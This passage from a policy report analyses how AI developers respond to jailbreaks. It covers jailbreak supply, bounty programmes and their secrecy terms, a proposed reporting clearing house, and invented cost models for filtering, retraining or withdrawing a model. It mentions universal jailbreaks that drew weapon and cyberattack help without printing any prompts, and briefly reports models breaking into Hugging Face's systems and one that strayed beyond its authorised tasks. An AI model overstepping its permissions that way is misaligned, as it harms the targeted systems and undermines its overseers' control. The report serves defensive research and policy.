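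The supply of jailbreaks also varies between models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that combined simple, public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Fixing one jailbreak in those two models would barely slow an attacker, but each fix could matter much more in the other two. A model that withstands one team's tests may still fail another's. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks in FAR.AI's leaderboard tests, yet Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention a universal jailbreak that got it to help with cyberattacks.

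All these times are for finding a first jailbreak. To learn whether fixes deplete the supply, testers would have to report a jailbreak, wait for the fix and then time the search for the next one. If successive jailbreaks took 6, 15 and 40 hours, the easy ones would be running out, whereas if they took 6, 7 and 6 hours, each fix would delay the same testers by less than a working day. Because testers improve with practice, even a constant time could mean that the model was getting harder to break.

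### Where can a researcher report a jailbreak?

A developer can't fix a jailbreak that nobody reports, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that most developers make reporting difficult. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers they found with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both offer bounties for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also has a newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, which it set up after the government suspended the model.

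| | OpenAI, weapons | Anthropic, weapons | Anthropic, cybersecurity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who can report | Accepted applicants | Accepted applicants | Anyone |
| Payment | Bounty | Bounty | None |
| Secrecy agreement | Covers all prompts and findings | Covers even fixed jailbreaks | None |
| Publication | Only with consent | Only with consent | After agreeing the timing |
| Telling other developers | Unclear | Unclear | Allowed |

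The programme with the fewest restrictions pays nothing. Researchers who want public credit may still report jailbreaks to it, but someone who could sell a jailbreak has no financial reason to do so. Vercel's firewall bounty, by contrast, paid $50,000 for each bypass.

Other developers offer less. Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), like Google, exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's in-product reporting and found they could flag a bad answer but not describe the technique behind it. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

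Other researchers have had similar experiences. Futurism reports that when Fire and Rokach told several leading developers about a universal jailbreak, some did not answer and others replied that jailbreaks were outside the scope of their bounties.

Researchers also take a legal risk, because testing for harmful answers can break a developer's usage rules. Promises not to sue people who report ordinary security flaws may not cover jailbreaks. Developers have legal worries too. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could help someone sue the developer for negligence. A company with this worry might prefer not to acknowledge a report, though it could also leave an email unanswered because its safety team is too busy.

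### Why developers want secrecy

Developers have a good reason to keep a jailbreak secret until they have fixed it, since criminals could otherwise use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but object to indefinite secrecy. Software researchers usually agree to keep a flaw secret for a few months at most, and they can still warn other affected companies during that time. Under the weapons bounties, a researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may be allowed to tell only one of them.

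The case for keeping some details secret permanently is stronger. A filter can stop a reported jailbreak almost every time and still miss variants, so publishing the full prompt could give attackers a useful starting point. The model's answers may also be dangerous to publish even after a fix, for example if they explain how to make a chemical weapon. Under Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal, researchers would keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They could also tell governments and other affected developers.

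Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic's cybersecurity programme is more open because the suspension of Fable 5 put the company under pressure, not because cyber jailbreaks are less dangerous. The timing supports this. But the programme may also be more open because defenders can use information about software flaws to protect themselves, while the public can do little with details of a biological weapon.

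Strict bounty terms can also drive researchers away. After OpenAI launched a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, users of the forum Hacker News complained that participants would have to stay silent even if the company rejected their report. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign such an agreement to report a problem, especially when they may not get paid. Researchers who distrust a company may publish instead, as one recently did with six Microsoft flaws.

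### A clearing house, and the missing dates

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to receive jailbreak reports year-round. It would check researchers' identities, grade each jailbreak by a shared standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once. Developers would have a limited time to fix the problem before the researcher could publish a general account of it. Developers would also fund the bounties, so a researcher could get paid without having to choose one company to report to.

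Part of this system already exists. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities, including MIT and Stanford, released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, the centre that has coordinated software fixes since 1988. But developers don't have to respond to those reports. The Frontier Model Forum has also arranged for its members to share information about jailbreaks, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to publish how much they share.

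In the meantime, developers could publish the standards they use to grade reports and let researchers appeal to an outside expert. That would address a conflict of interest in the current bounties, where the company that pays for a serious jailbreak also decides whether it is serious. Anthropic's draft severity scale is a first step for cybersecurity, but the weapons bounties still use standards that participants can't see.

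Arora and colleagues could study how quickly software makers release patches because CERT/CC and public databases had recorded the dates. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, outsiders can't see how quickly AI developers respond to jailbreaks, partly because of the secrecy agreements. The clearing house would publish the number and severity of jailbreaks for each model and how long they took to fix. Single cases are a poor substitute for these records. Fable 5, for example, was offline for 18 days, but negotiations with the government may have taken up much of that time.

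To measure supply, the clearing house would also have to record how long each fix lasted before somebody reported another jailbreak of the same class, and roughly how many people were looking for one. A long gap could mean the fix worked well, or just that researchers had moved on to a newer model.

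## For one new attack class, when is retraining worth its cost?

A developer that learns of a new attack class should usually add a filter at once. Retraining the model as well is worthwhile only if it will then stay in service long enough for the benefits to exceed the cost. System administrators face a similar decision about when to install a software patch, and researchers developed a formula for that decision in 2002.

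### The best day to install a software patch

An administrator who installs a patch too early may get a faulty one, and an administrator who waits too long may get hacked. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, modelled both risks. The chance that a patch has an undiscovered fault falls with time, because other people install it and report problems. The chance of a break-in rises as attack tools spread. Their advice is to install the patch on the first day t when

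p_fail(t) · e_recover + e_patch ≤ p_breach(t) · e_breach

The left side is the cost of installing the patch that day, which is the work of installation plus the chance of a hidden fault times the cost of recovering from it. The right side is the chance of a break-in times the cost of recovering from that. On a graph, this is the day the two curves cross.

To estimate the falling curve, Beattie and colleagues examined 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in a public catalogue of software flaws. Vendors had released patches for 112 of them and later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, or 18%. Half of the bad patches were discovered within 17.5 days, though one took 500. Three of the replacements were also faulty. The rising curve varies too much between sites to measure in general, so the researchers suggested waiting either 10 or 30 days, when reports of faults slowed down. Both figures are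 rough because they rest on 20 bad patches. The researchers also admit that their advice depends on other people ignoring it, since somebody has to install a patch early to find its faults.

Suppose a bad patch and a break-in would do equal harm. Waiting to install the patch then helps only while the chance of a hidden fault falls faster than the chance of a break-in rises, so the best day to install it isn't always the day when the two curves cross. For example, if the chance of a fault starts at 18% and halves every 17.5 days, while the chance of a break-in starts at zero and grows by one percentage point a day, the curves cross on day 11, when the two risks add up to about 23%. Installing the patch immediately would carry only the 18% risk.

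Attackers have also become much faster. Mandiant measures the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw. In 2018 it was 63 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates it at minus seven days, meaning that, on average, the first known attack came a week before the patch. The average covers only exploited flaws, but for those the rising curve is already high on the day the patch comes out.

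In *Software Updates Strategies*, Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022) collected data on 350 campaigns by 86 sophisticated hacking groups and worked out which would have succeeded against companies with different update habits. A company that waited a month before each update had 4.9 times the odds of compromise of one that updated immediately, and a company that waited three months had 9.1 times the odds. If the fastest company had a 20% chance of compromise, 4.9 times the odds would mean a 55% chance. But a company could skip 88% of updates, installing only those that fixed publicly known flaws, with hardly any increase in risk.

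GitHub now makes a similar distinction. Its update tool, Dependabot, waits three days before proposing an ordinary update but proposes security updates immediately (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). The wait is mainly a defence against malicious releases, which people usually catch within hours (GitHub, *The case for a cooldown*).

The best timing also depends on the organisation's priorities. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams, in *Information Security Trade-offs and Optimal Patching Policies*, simulated a military organisation and a financial one. The military organisation, which cared less about cost, tended to patch its network as soon as a patch arrived. Neither patched individual users' machines outside the regular schedule, because that was too expensive.

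A developer of a hosted model can't wait for other people to find the faults in a retrained version, because nobody else has it. The developer has to find them through its own testing or by releasing the new version to a few users first. Unlike Beattie and colleagues' administrator, though, it can use a filter for protection in the meantime.

### A cost model for one attack class

The cost model below is an illustration for this report, and its dollar figures are invented. It adds up the costs of each response from the day the developer learns of the attack until the AI model is retired.

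| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| h | Harm per day with no defence | $50,000 |
| d_f | Days until the filter is live | 2 |
| d_r | Days until the retrained model is live | 60 |
| a_f | Share of harm that remains with the filter | 0.10 |
| a_r | Share of harm that remains after retraining | 0.05 |
| b | Daily cost of the filter | $8,000 |
| K | One-off cost of retraining | $1.5 million |
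| T | Days the model will remain in service | 180 |

The value of h is the hardest of these to estimate. It should include only the harm that attackers couldn't do without the jailbreak. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that developers measure this kind of added risk against different baselines, so two companies could assign very different values of h to the same jailbreak. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) suggests one way to calculate it, which is to multiply the number of attempted attacks by the damage from a successful one and by the increase in the chance of success. If attackers make ten attempts a year, a successful attack does $1 billion of damage, and the jailbreak raises the chance of success by 0.2 percentage points, the added harm is $20 million a year, or about $55,000 a day.

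The filter's daily cost, b, covers computing and false positives. A service with 10 million requests a day might wrongly block 0.05% of them. If each blocked request costs a user $1, false positives cost $5,000 a day, and computing could add $3,000.

K includes the expected cost of any new faults. It might be $1.14 million for engineering and testing, plus $0.36 million for an 18% chance of a $2 million fault. Computing may be a small part of K. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) reports that two ways of retraining a small Llama model took 4.2 and 5.5 hours, while a filter that adds a safety example to the prompt added 0.05 seconds per query. On the same hardware, the filter would take as much time as the retraining after 300,000 to 400,000 queries, which a large service might receive in an hour.

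If the developer relies on the filter alone, the total cost is

h·d_f + (a_f·h + b)(T − d_f)

The first term is the harm done before the filter goes live. Each day after that adds the harm from attacks that get past the filter, plus the cost of running it.

If the developer only retrains, the total is

h·d_r + K + a_r·h(T − d_r)

If it uses a filter until the retrained model is ready and then removes the filter, the total is

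h·d_f + (a_f·h + b)(d_r − d_f) + K + a_r·h(T − d_r)

Two rules follow. While the developer waits for the retrained model, each day costs h without a filter and a_f·h + b with one. The filter is therefore worth using if

h(1 − a_f) > b

Once the filter is running, retraining changes nothing until day d_r. From then on, it saves the difference between a_f·h + b and a_r·h each day. Retraining pays if those savings exceed its cost:

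[(a_f − a_r)h + b](T − d_r) > K

The second rule doesn't include how quickly the developer built the filter, because retraining later doesn't change the harm done before the filter went live.

### The example worked through

The filter easily passes its test. It prevents $45,000 of harm a day and costs $8,000.

| Response | Harm before any fix | Harm and filter costs afterwards | Retraining | Total |
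| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No action | $9.0 million | – | – | $9.0 million |
| Retraining only | $3.0 million | $0.3 million | $1.5 million | $4.8 million |
| Filter, then retraining | $0.1 million | $1.054 million | $1.5 million | $2.654 million |
| Filter only | $0.1 million | $2.314 million | – | $2.414 million |

The filter alone is cheapest. Retraining would save $10,500 a day for the last 120 days, or $1.26 million, which is $240,000 less than it costs. It would take about 143 days of savings to pay for itself, so it is worthwhile only if the model stays in service for more than about 203 days.

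Retraining without a filter costs nearly twice as much as either plan that includes one, because the attack goes unblocked for 60 days. That result is much more robust than the ranking of the two cheapest plans, whose costs differ by only about 10%.

The filter also makes it cheaper to test the retrained model thoroughly. Each extra day of testing costs $10,500 in delayed savings with the filter running and $47,500 without it. If a serious fault would cost $2 million, another day of testing is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that fault by about half a percentage point with the filter, or 2.4 points without it.

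### What would change the answer

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Example | Retraining pays if it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm per day, undefended | $50,000 | above $90,000 |
| Daily cost of the filter | $8,000 | above $10,000 |
| Harm remaining with the filter | 10% | above 14% |
| Harm remaining after retraining | 5% | below 1% |
| Days to retrain | 60 | 37 or fewer |
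| Cost of retraining | $1.5 million | below $1.26 million |
| Days left in service | 180 | 203 or more |

Several of these changes are small. For example, another 2,000 wrongly blocked requests a day, at $1 each, would make the plans cost the same. Developers can't measure the share of harm that gets past a filter precisely enough to tell 10% from 14%, so in a case this close they should probably decide on other grounds, such as whether their engineers have more urgent work.

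How long the retrained model stays in service can decide whether retraining is worth its cost. Fable 5.1 replaced Fable 5 after twelve weeks. On that schedule, the retrained model in the example would be in use for only 24 days and save $252,000, a sixth of the cost of retraining. Retraining can also stop preventing harm before the model is retired, if an open model becomes able to give attackers the same help. T should then end on that date.

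Faster retraining would help more than the table shows. Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that adds newly found jailbreaks to its training data and updates both the classifiers and the main model every 24 hours. If d_r were one day, retraining alone would cost about $2.0 million in the example, less than the filter. But a large general model probably takes far longer to retrain and test.

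#### Keeping the filter after retraining

In the example, $8,000 of the $10,500 a day that retraining saves comes from removing the filter. But website owners often keep a virtual patch after repairing the flaw, and model developers may likewise keep the filter after retraining. If they do, and the two defences fail independently, only 0.5% of the harm gets past both. Retraining then saves $4,750 a day, and the model would have to stay in service for more than 376 days to repay the cost of retraining.

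Whether to keep it depends on how much harm the filter still prevents. In the example it would prevent $2,250 a day after retraining, well below its cost of $8,000. With a more harmful jailbreak it would be worth keeping. For a model with 180 days left, the cheapest response changes with the daily harm:

| Daily harm with no defence | Cheapest response |
| --- | --- |
| Below about $8,900 | No action |
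| $8,900 to $90,000 | Filter only |
| $90,000 to $178,000 | Filter, then retrain and remove the filter |
| Above $178,000 | Filter, then retrain and keep the filter |

The last boundary depends on the filter and the retrained model failing independently. If every attack that got past the retrained model also got past the filter, keeping the filter would have no benefit at any level of harm.

#### A filter that gets worse

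The model so far assumes that the filter works equally well throughout. If attackers gradually find ways around it, retraining looks better, because more of the harm comes late. Let the share of harm that gets past the filter rise by g each day after release. The extra harm that retraining avoids is then

h·g[(T − d_f)² − (d_r − d_f)²]/2

This assumes that the retrained model doesn't also get worse. In the example, the extra harm closes the $240,000 gap if g is about 0.034 percentage points a day, or one point a month. At that rate, the filter would be letting through 16% of the harm by the end of the model's service.

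The detector that Piet and colleagues left without updates lost about 0.6 points a month. At that rate, the avoided harm would be about $137,000, more than half of the gap but not all. A filter under deliberate attack could decline faster. But weekly updates kept the detector effective, so a developer should update its filter first. It should count the decline in favour of retraining only if updates don't keep the filter effective.

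A filter can also fail suddenly. *AdaptiveGuard* reports that filters like Llama Guard stopped as few as 12% of attacks when the attack type was missing from their training data. If a new variant cut the block rate of the example's filter to 12% for two days, it would cause an extra $78,000 of harm. Four such lapses after day 60 would be enough to justify the cost of retraining, if the retrained model stopped the same variants.

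#### Waiting to learn more

A developer rarely knows the daily harm, h, when the first report arrives. With a filter in place, it can watch its logs for a while before committing $1.5 million to retraining. If h is equally likely to be $20,000 or $150,000, retraining immediately loses $420,000 in the first case and gains $360,000 in the second, for an average loss of $30,000.

Suppose the developer could learn from two weeks of logs which case it is in. It would then retrain only in the second case. The delay reduces its gain in that case to $143,000, but the average gain across both cases is about $72,000. Ioannidis and colleagues mention earlier work that analyzes software patches this way, putting a financial value on the option to wait. The option is worth less if the developer can learn little from the logs, for instance because the attackers are few and careful.

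### When to withdraw the model

Beattie and colleagues left withdrawal out of their model, arguing that anyone who can do without a service when a flaw appears probably shouldn't be running it. That is too strict for AI models, whose users can often switch to an older version for a few days.

Let v be the daily value of the service beyond what users could get from the best available substitute. Withdrawing the model for a day prevents the remaining harm and saves the cost of the filter, but loses v. It is justified for as long as the harm and the filter cost together exceed v:

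- Before the filter is live, h > v.
- With the filter running, a_f·h + b > v.
- After retraining, if the developer has removed the filter, a_r·h > v.

In the example, withdrawal would be justified only if v were below $50,000 a day during the first two days, or below $13,000 a day while the filter is running. A popular model is worth far more than that. If 100 million people each gained one cent a day from using Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.8, v would be $1 million a day, and withdrawal would make sense only if the jailbreak did more than $1 million of harm a day.

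The same rule can justify withdrawing part of a service. Suppose the jailbreak works only for cybersecurity requests, which account for 4% of the value, or $40,000 a day, while the harm is $50,000 a day. The developer should then send those requests to an older model for the two days before the filter is ready. Once the filter is live, the remaining cost falls to $13,000 a day and the developer should restore full service. The temporary switch saves $20,000 in total, assuming the older model gives attackers nothing useful.

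Shutting down can have dangers of its own. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2011) allows an operator whose reactor has safety equipment out of action to compare the risk of shutting down with the risk of continuing to run, because the change to shutdown can cause accidents. If every option is too dangerous, the operator should look for ways to reduce the risk, and shouldn't use the danger of one option to excuse another. For an AI model, the equivalent danger is that defenders lose a tool they were using to find and repair flaws, so v should include that loss.

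### Why expected cost misleads for catastrophes

A harm of $50,000 a day could mean 100 frauds of $500 each, or a 1-in-200,000 daily chance of a catastrophe that does $10 billion of damage. The expected cost is the same, so under the model, the filter alone is the better choice in both cases, but that conclusion is much less trustworthy for the catastrophe.

With the catastrophe, the developer can't count on experience to reveal an error in h in time. At 100 frauds a day, complaints would soon expose one. But even with no defence, there is a 99.9% chance that the catastrophe would not happen within 180 days, so six months without one is almost no evidence that the filter works.

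The estimate may also be badly wrong, because nobody knows the true chance to within a factor of ten. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call estimates of AI risk highly unreliable. If the true chance is 1 in 20,000 a day, the expected harm is $500,000 a day, and the cheapest response changes from using the filter alone to retraining and keeping the filter.

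Averages also treat losses as interchangeable. A company can set money aside to compensate victims of fraud, but it can't compensate for mass deaths, and it would probably go bankrupt long before it had paid for $10 billion of damage. So the company gets the $240,000 saved on retraining, while other people bear the small increase in the chance of catastrophe.

### What a fixed risk limit changes

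Other dangerous industries deal with this by setting a limit on risk in advance. Koessler and colleagues give the example of US aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely must be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. A developer with such a limit first rules out every response to the attack that would leave the risk above it, then picks the cheapest of the rest.

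The table applies this to the catastrophe in the example, on the assumption that each fix reduces the chance of catastrophe by the same proportion as it reduces harm.

| Response | Expected cost | Chance of catastrophe in 180 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No action | $9.0 million | 1 in 1,100 |
| Retraining only | $4.8 million | 1 in 3,000 |
| Filter only | $2.414 million | 1 in 10,100 |
| Filter, then retrain and remove the filter | $2.654 million | 1 in 14,500 |
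| Filter, then retrain and keep the filter | $3.344 million | 1 in 23,800 |

With a limit of 1 in 20,000, only the last response is acceptable, although it costs $930,000 more than the filter alone. The developer should retrain and keep the filter, even though retraining costs more than it saves and the filter costs more than the harm it prevents. If the developer couldn't retrain, it could run the model with the filter for about 80 days before reaching the limit, and would then have to withdraw the model.

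The nuclear guide uses the same idea of a limited amount of exposure. While safety equipment is out of action, the added chance of damage to the reactor core should stay below one in a million each time. If the outage adds risk at a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the operator has just under four days to make the repair. For a one-off extension, the NRC accepts up to 1 in 100,000 if the operator takes effective temporary measures to reduce the risk. A filter on a model that is waiting for retraining plays a similar part. The guide describes its figures as approximate and tells staff to weigh them alongside other engineering evidence. (These are the 2011 figures; the NRC issued a revised guide in 2021.)

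Some industries set two limits on risk. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year for each plant, and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Under a widely used rule for risks between two such limits, an operator must keep making improvements unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In the worked example, retraining is a poor investment because it costs $1.5 million and brings $1.26 million of benefit. But a cost 19% above the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate, so a developer that followed this rule would retrain.

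AI companies mostly don't set limits of this kind. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, they use capability thresholds, which require extra safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. A developer can use such a threshold to decide whether a model needs a filter, but not how long to tolerate a jailbreak that gets past the filter.

Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a risk limit in advance stops a company from deciding that the risk is acceptable after it has seen the estimate. But the company still produces the estimate, and a limit gives it a reason to produce a low one. They therefore recommend that risk limits inform decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates improve, and they think governments are the most legitimate bodies to set the limits.

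A deadline is easier to check than a probability. In an example from Clymer and colleagues, a developer promises to bring the risk back down within a month of seeing it rise towards the limit, and to restrict access if it can't. Clymer and colleagues tested whether a month is short enough by simulating the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that defeated every safeguard. The risk took three months to pass the limit, because the inexperienced simulated attackers needed at least two weeks, and often much longer, to carry out an attack. They call the simulation a toy model and the month arbitrary.

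Their result also shows a weakness in the cost model above, which assumes that every undefended day does the same harm. A jailbreak that works for two days may do almost no harm if an attack takes months of help from the model. But if a few answers are enough, most of the harm may come in the first hours, before even a filter added within two days could prevent it. Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open. The developer would have to rely on safeguards already in place, such as a wide safety margin, or withdraw access as soon as the jailbreak was reported.

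## For a steady stream of attacks, how often should the model be retrained?

A developer that keeps learning of new attack classes should filter each one as it appears, then retrain the model every few months against all the classes filtered since the last retraining. A retraining that isn't worth its cost for one class may be worth it for three. Leading developers already release new models about that often, and adding the repairs to the next planned release is usually cheaper than a separate retraining.

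### How companies schedule software patches

Companies that run a lot of software also choose between installing each patch as it arrives and saving patches up for a regular date. Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Zhang studied this choice with game theory in *Security Patch Management* (2008). In their model, a vendor decides how often to release patches and a customer decides how often to install them. Total losses are lowest when the two schedules match, because no finished patch then sits unused. But each side considers only its own costs, so their schedules may differ.

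The vendor could pay part of the customer's installation costs or accept liability for part of the damage from attacks. Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Zhang found that sharing the costs can align the schedules, while liability alone can't produce the best outcome unless the schedules already match.

Most users of a hosted model get a new version as soon as the developer releases it, so there is only one schedule. But businesses that build on the model may want to retest their products before switching, so developers keep some old versions available. Anthropic still offers Mythos 5.1 to vetted security teams, according to its product page *Claude Fable 5.2*. A developer has to keep the filters running on any old version it offers, or attackers will use that one. It can also encourage customers to switch by charging less for the new version, which works like cost sharing. Fable 5.2 costs a fifth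 less than Fable 5.1, although Anthropic probably had commercial reasons for the cut.

Ioannidis and colleagues looked only at the customer's side. They treated patches as arriving at random because a customer with many vendors can't match all their schedules. The simulated organisations chose a regular patching schedule for the year but could pay extra to install a patch between scheduled dates. The table gives the results when an unscheduled patch costs three times as much as a scheduled one.

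| Organisation and system | Unscheduled patches a year | Longest wait for a patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Military, network | 6 | Half a day |
| Military, users' machines | 5 | 6 days |
| Financial, network | 0.75 | 3.5 days |
| Financial, users' machines | 2.2 | 10 days |

The network received about six patches a year, all for serious flaws. Users' machines received about three and a half times as many, for less serious flaws, and both organisations delayed most of those patches. Ioannidis and colleagues based their inputs on conversations with practitioners rather than measured losses, so the pattern is more reliable than the numbers.

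When an urgent case comes up between regular retraining dates, a model developer can add a filter and retrain later, which takes fewer resources than retraining immediately.

### The best interval between retrainings

Suppose λ new attack classes appear each day, and the developer retrains every τ days at a cost of K each time. Until the next retraining, each filtered class costs the developer s = (a_f − a_r)h + b a day, where (a_f − a_r)h is the daily harm from attacks that get past the filter but wouldn't get past a retrained model, and b is the daily cost of the filter.

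Between one retraining and the next, λτ new classes appear. A class that appears just after a retraining waits τ days for the next one, while a class that appears just before it hardly waits at all. The average wait is τ/2, so waiting costs λτ × s × τ/2 in each round. Dividing by τ and adding the cost of retraining gives the average daily cost:

K/τ + λsτ/2

Retraining more often raises the first term and lowers the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

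τ* = √(2K/(λs))

In the invented example for a single attack, K was $1.5 million and s was $10,500. With those values, if a new class of attack appears every 30 days, it is best to retrain about every 93 days.

| Days between retrainings | Retraining, per day | Waiting, per day | Total per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | $50,000 | $5,300 | $55,300 |
| 60 | $25,000 | $10,500 | $35,500 |
| 93 | $16,100 | $16,300 | $32,400 |
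| 180 | $8,300 | $31,500 | $39,800 |
| 365 | $4,100 | $63,900 | $68,000 |

At 93 days, each retraining covers about three classes. It repays its cost after 48 days, compared with 143 days for a single class.

The developer doesn't need to get the interval exactly right. Retraining every 60 days instead of every 93 adds only 10% to the cost, and an interval twice or half as long as the best one adds 25%. The square root also reduces the effect of bad estimates. A developer that thinks attacks are four times as frequent as they are will choose an interval half as long as the best one, which adds the same 25%.

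If attacks really come four times as often, the best interval falls to about 46 days. Retraining takes 60 days in the example, so the developer would have to start each round before finishing the previous one. The new round would begin from weights that lacked the previous round's changes, and engineers would have to combine the two sets of changes. Waiting for each round to finish would cost only about 3% more, so overlapping them is probably not worth the trouble.

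The formula also assumes that a retrained model covers every attack found before its release. If retraining and testing take 60 days, the new model may cover only the attacks known when the work began. The filter for each class of attack then has to stay in place another 60 days, which adds $21,000 a day to the cost regardless of the retraining interval. The best interval is still 93 days, but a filter has to last 106 days on average and up to 153. Halving the 60 days would save $10,500 a day, far more than most developers could save by adjusting the schedule.

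### What the formula leaves out

An attack stops mattering once open models can give attackers the same help, and the developer can then remove its filter without retraining. If that takes 180 days and one new class of attack appears each month, a developer that never retrained would have about six filters running, at a cost of $63,000 a day. Retraining every 93 days would bring the total to about $53,400 a day, including the 60-day delay, but the inputs are too rough to be sure of such a small saving. With four new classes a month, the benefit is much clearer, since retraining every 60 days would cut the total from $252,000 to $151,000 a day.

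Combining filters in one classifier can also reduce their cost. If each new class then adds $2,000 a day instead of $8,000, the best interval rises to about 141 days. But false positives can become more of a nuisance as they accumulate. A user who doesn't mind being wrongly blocked once a month may switch to a competitor if it happens every day. If each extra filter costs $1,000 a day more than the one before, the best interval falls to about 80 days.

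Retraining may not let the developer remove its filters. Fable 5.2 is the second new version since Fable 5, and it still sends many questions about biology and cybersecurity to weaker models. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work and GPT-6.2 Sol*, reports that OpenAI's latest models have tighter cybersecurity safeguards, which also restrict some legitimate research. These safeguards cover whole subjects, so a developer would probably keep them even if retraining had stopped every known jailbreak. If the developer also keeps its filters against particular attack classes, retraining saves only $4,750 a day for each class, and the best interval is about 138 days.

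Attacks may also arrive in clusters, for example when somebody publishes a technique that leads to several new jailbreaks. Clusters don't change the average cost of a fixed schedule, but they are a reason to schedule retraining by the number of attacks awaiting a fix instead of by date. If attacks arrive independently at random, retraining whenever a third new class appears would cost about $27,200 a day, a sixth less than retraining every 93 days. (Both figures leave out the 60-day delay.) A cluster of six new classes would cost $63,000 a day, so an extra retraining would pay for itself if it brought the repair forward by 24 days.

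Attackers also respond to repairs. If half of the extra harm that retraining prevents came back through other attacks, the best interval would rise only to about 99 days, because most of the saving comes from removing filters. The new weights may also have new weaknesses. If attackers found one new class of attack on the day of each release, the developer would always have one more filter running, which would cost $10,500 a day however often it retrained. Each release would also bring $100,000 of harm before the new filter was ready, which would raise the best interval to about 96 days.

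A change in how often new attacks appear would affect the best interval more. If repairs used up the easy attacks and new classes appeared only a quarter as often, the best interval would double to about 185 days.

### Using planned releases

Anthropic and OpenAI have been releasing new versions of their strongest models every ten to twelve weeks. The table also includes Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model for everyday work. The dates come from Axios, Riley and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

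| Model | Release date in 2026 | Days since previous version listed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 84 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 69 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 75 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | – |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | 49 |

These intervals are close to 93 days only by coincidence, because the dollar figures behind that result are invented. The developers also had commercial reasons for their timing. But repairing jailbreaks as part of a release is much cheaper, because the developer is already paying to train and test a new model. The extra cost is mainly from preparing the attack data and running more tests.

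Suppose this costs $200,000 per release. With releases every 75 days, the extra work would cost about $2,700 a day, and the delay before the model is retrained against new attacks would cost $13,100 a day. The total of $15,800 a day is less than half the cost of the best schedule of special retrainings.

A special retraining between releases would rarely be worthwhile. It can bring a repair forward by at most 75 days, even for an attack class that appears just too late for one release. To justify its $1.5 million cost, it would have to save at least $20,000 a day. In the example, that takes two attack classes that both just missed the deadline for the next release.

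OpenAI has used planned releases in roughly this way. For GPT-5.6, it mainly improved the defences around the model, adding probes and covering more of the universal jailbreaks found in automated tests. For GPT-6 Astra, it put more work into the model itself. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so failures fell by about four-fifths. OpenAI reports that the improvement held up in longer tasks. OpenAI chose the tests, and the results don't show how much effort an attacker who adapts would need, but they suggest that a regular release can make the model itself much more resistant to jailbreaks.

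The filter still has to block attacks until the next model is released. Fable 5.1 came out 62 days after Fable 5 returned with its new classifier. Even if Anthropic had trained Fable 5.1 to resist that jailbreak, users of Fable 5 would have depended on the classifier for those two months.

Planned releases can also be delayed or cancelled. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was a few weeks late by 1 September. OpenAI had paused the training of new models for two weeks after some of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It later cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within the tasks it was authorised to do. Any jailbreak repairs in that model would have had to wait for the next release, even if they worked.

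In the example, a 30-day delay with three classes waiting would cost $945,000, less than a special retraining, so the developer should usually keep updating its filters and wait. If it expected a delay of more than 48 days, and could finish a special retraining soon enough to avoid it, the special retraining would be cheaper.

Frequent releases also give developers more chances to introduce faults. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026), early testers of GPT-6.2 complained that the model got stuck in unproductive loops, gave confusing answers and stopped tasks before finishing them. OpenAI thinks some testers missed last-minute improvements. There is no evidence that jailbreak repairs caused these problems, but a developer that releases a model every ten weeks has little time to find such faults before users do.

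### When the developer bears only part of the harm

Much of the harm from a jailbreak falls on outsiders, so a developer that considers only its own losses may retrain too rarely. The next table compares the best retraining interval for society with the one a developer would choose if it bore a quarter of the harm. The developer still counts the full cost of the filter, because it pays for the computing and may lose customers over false positives.

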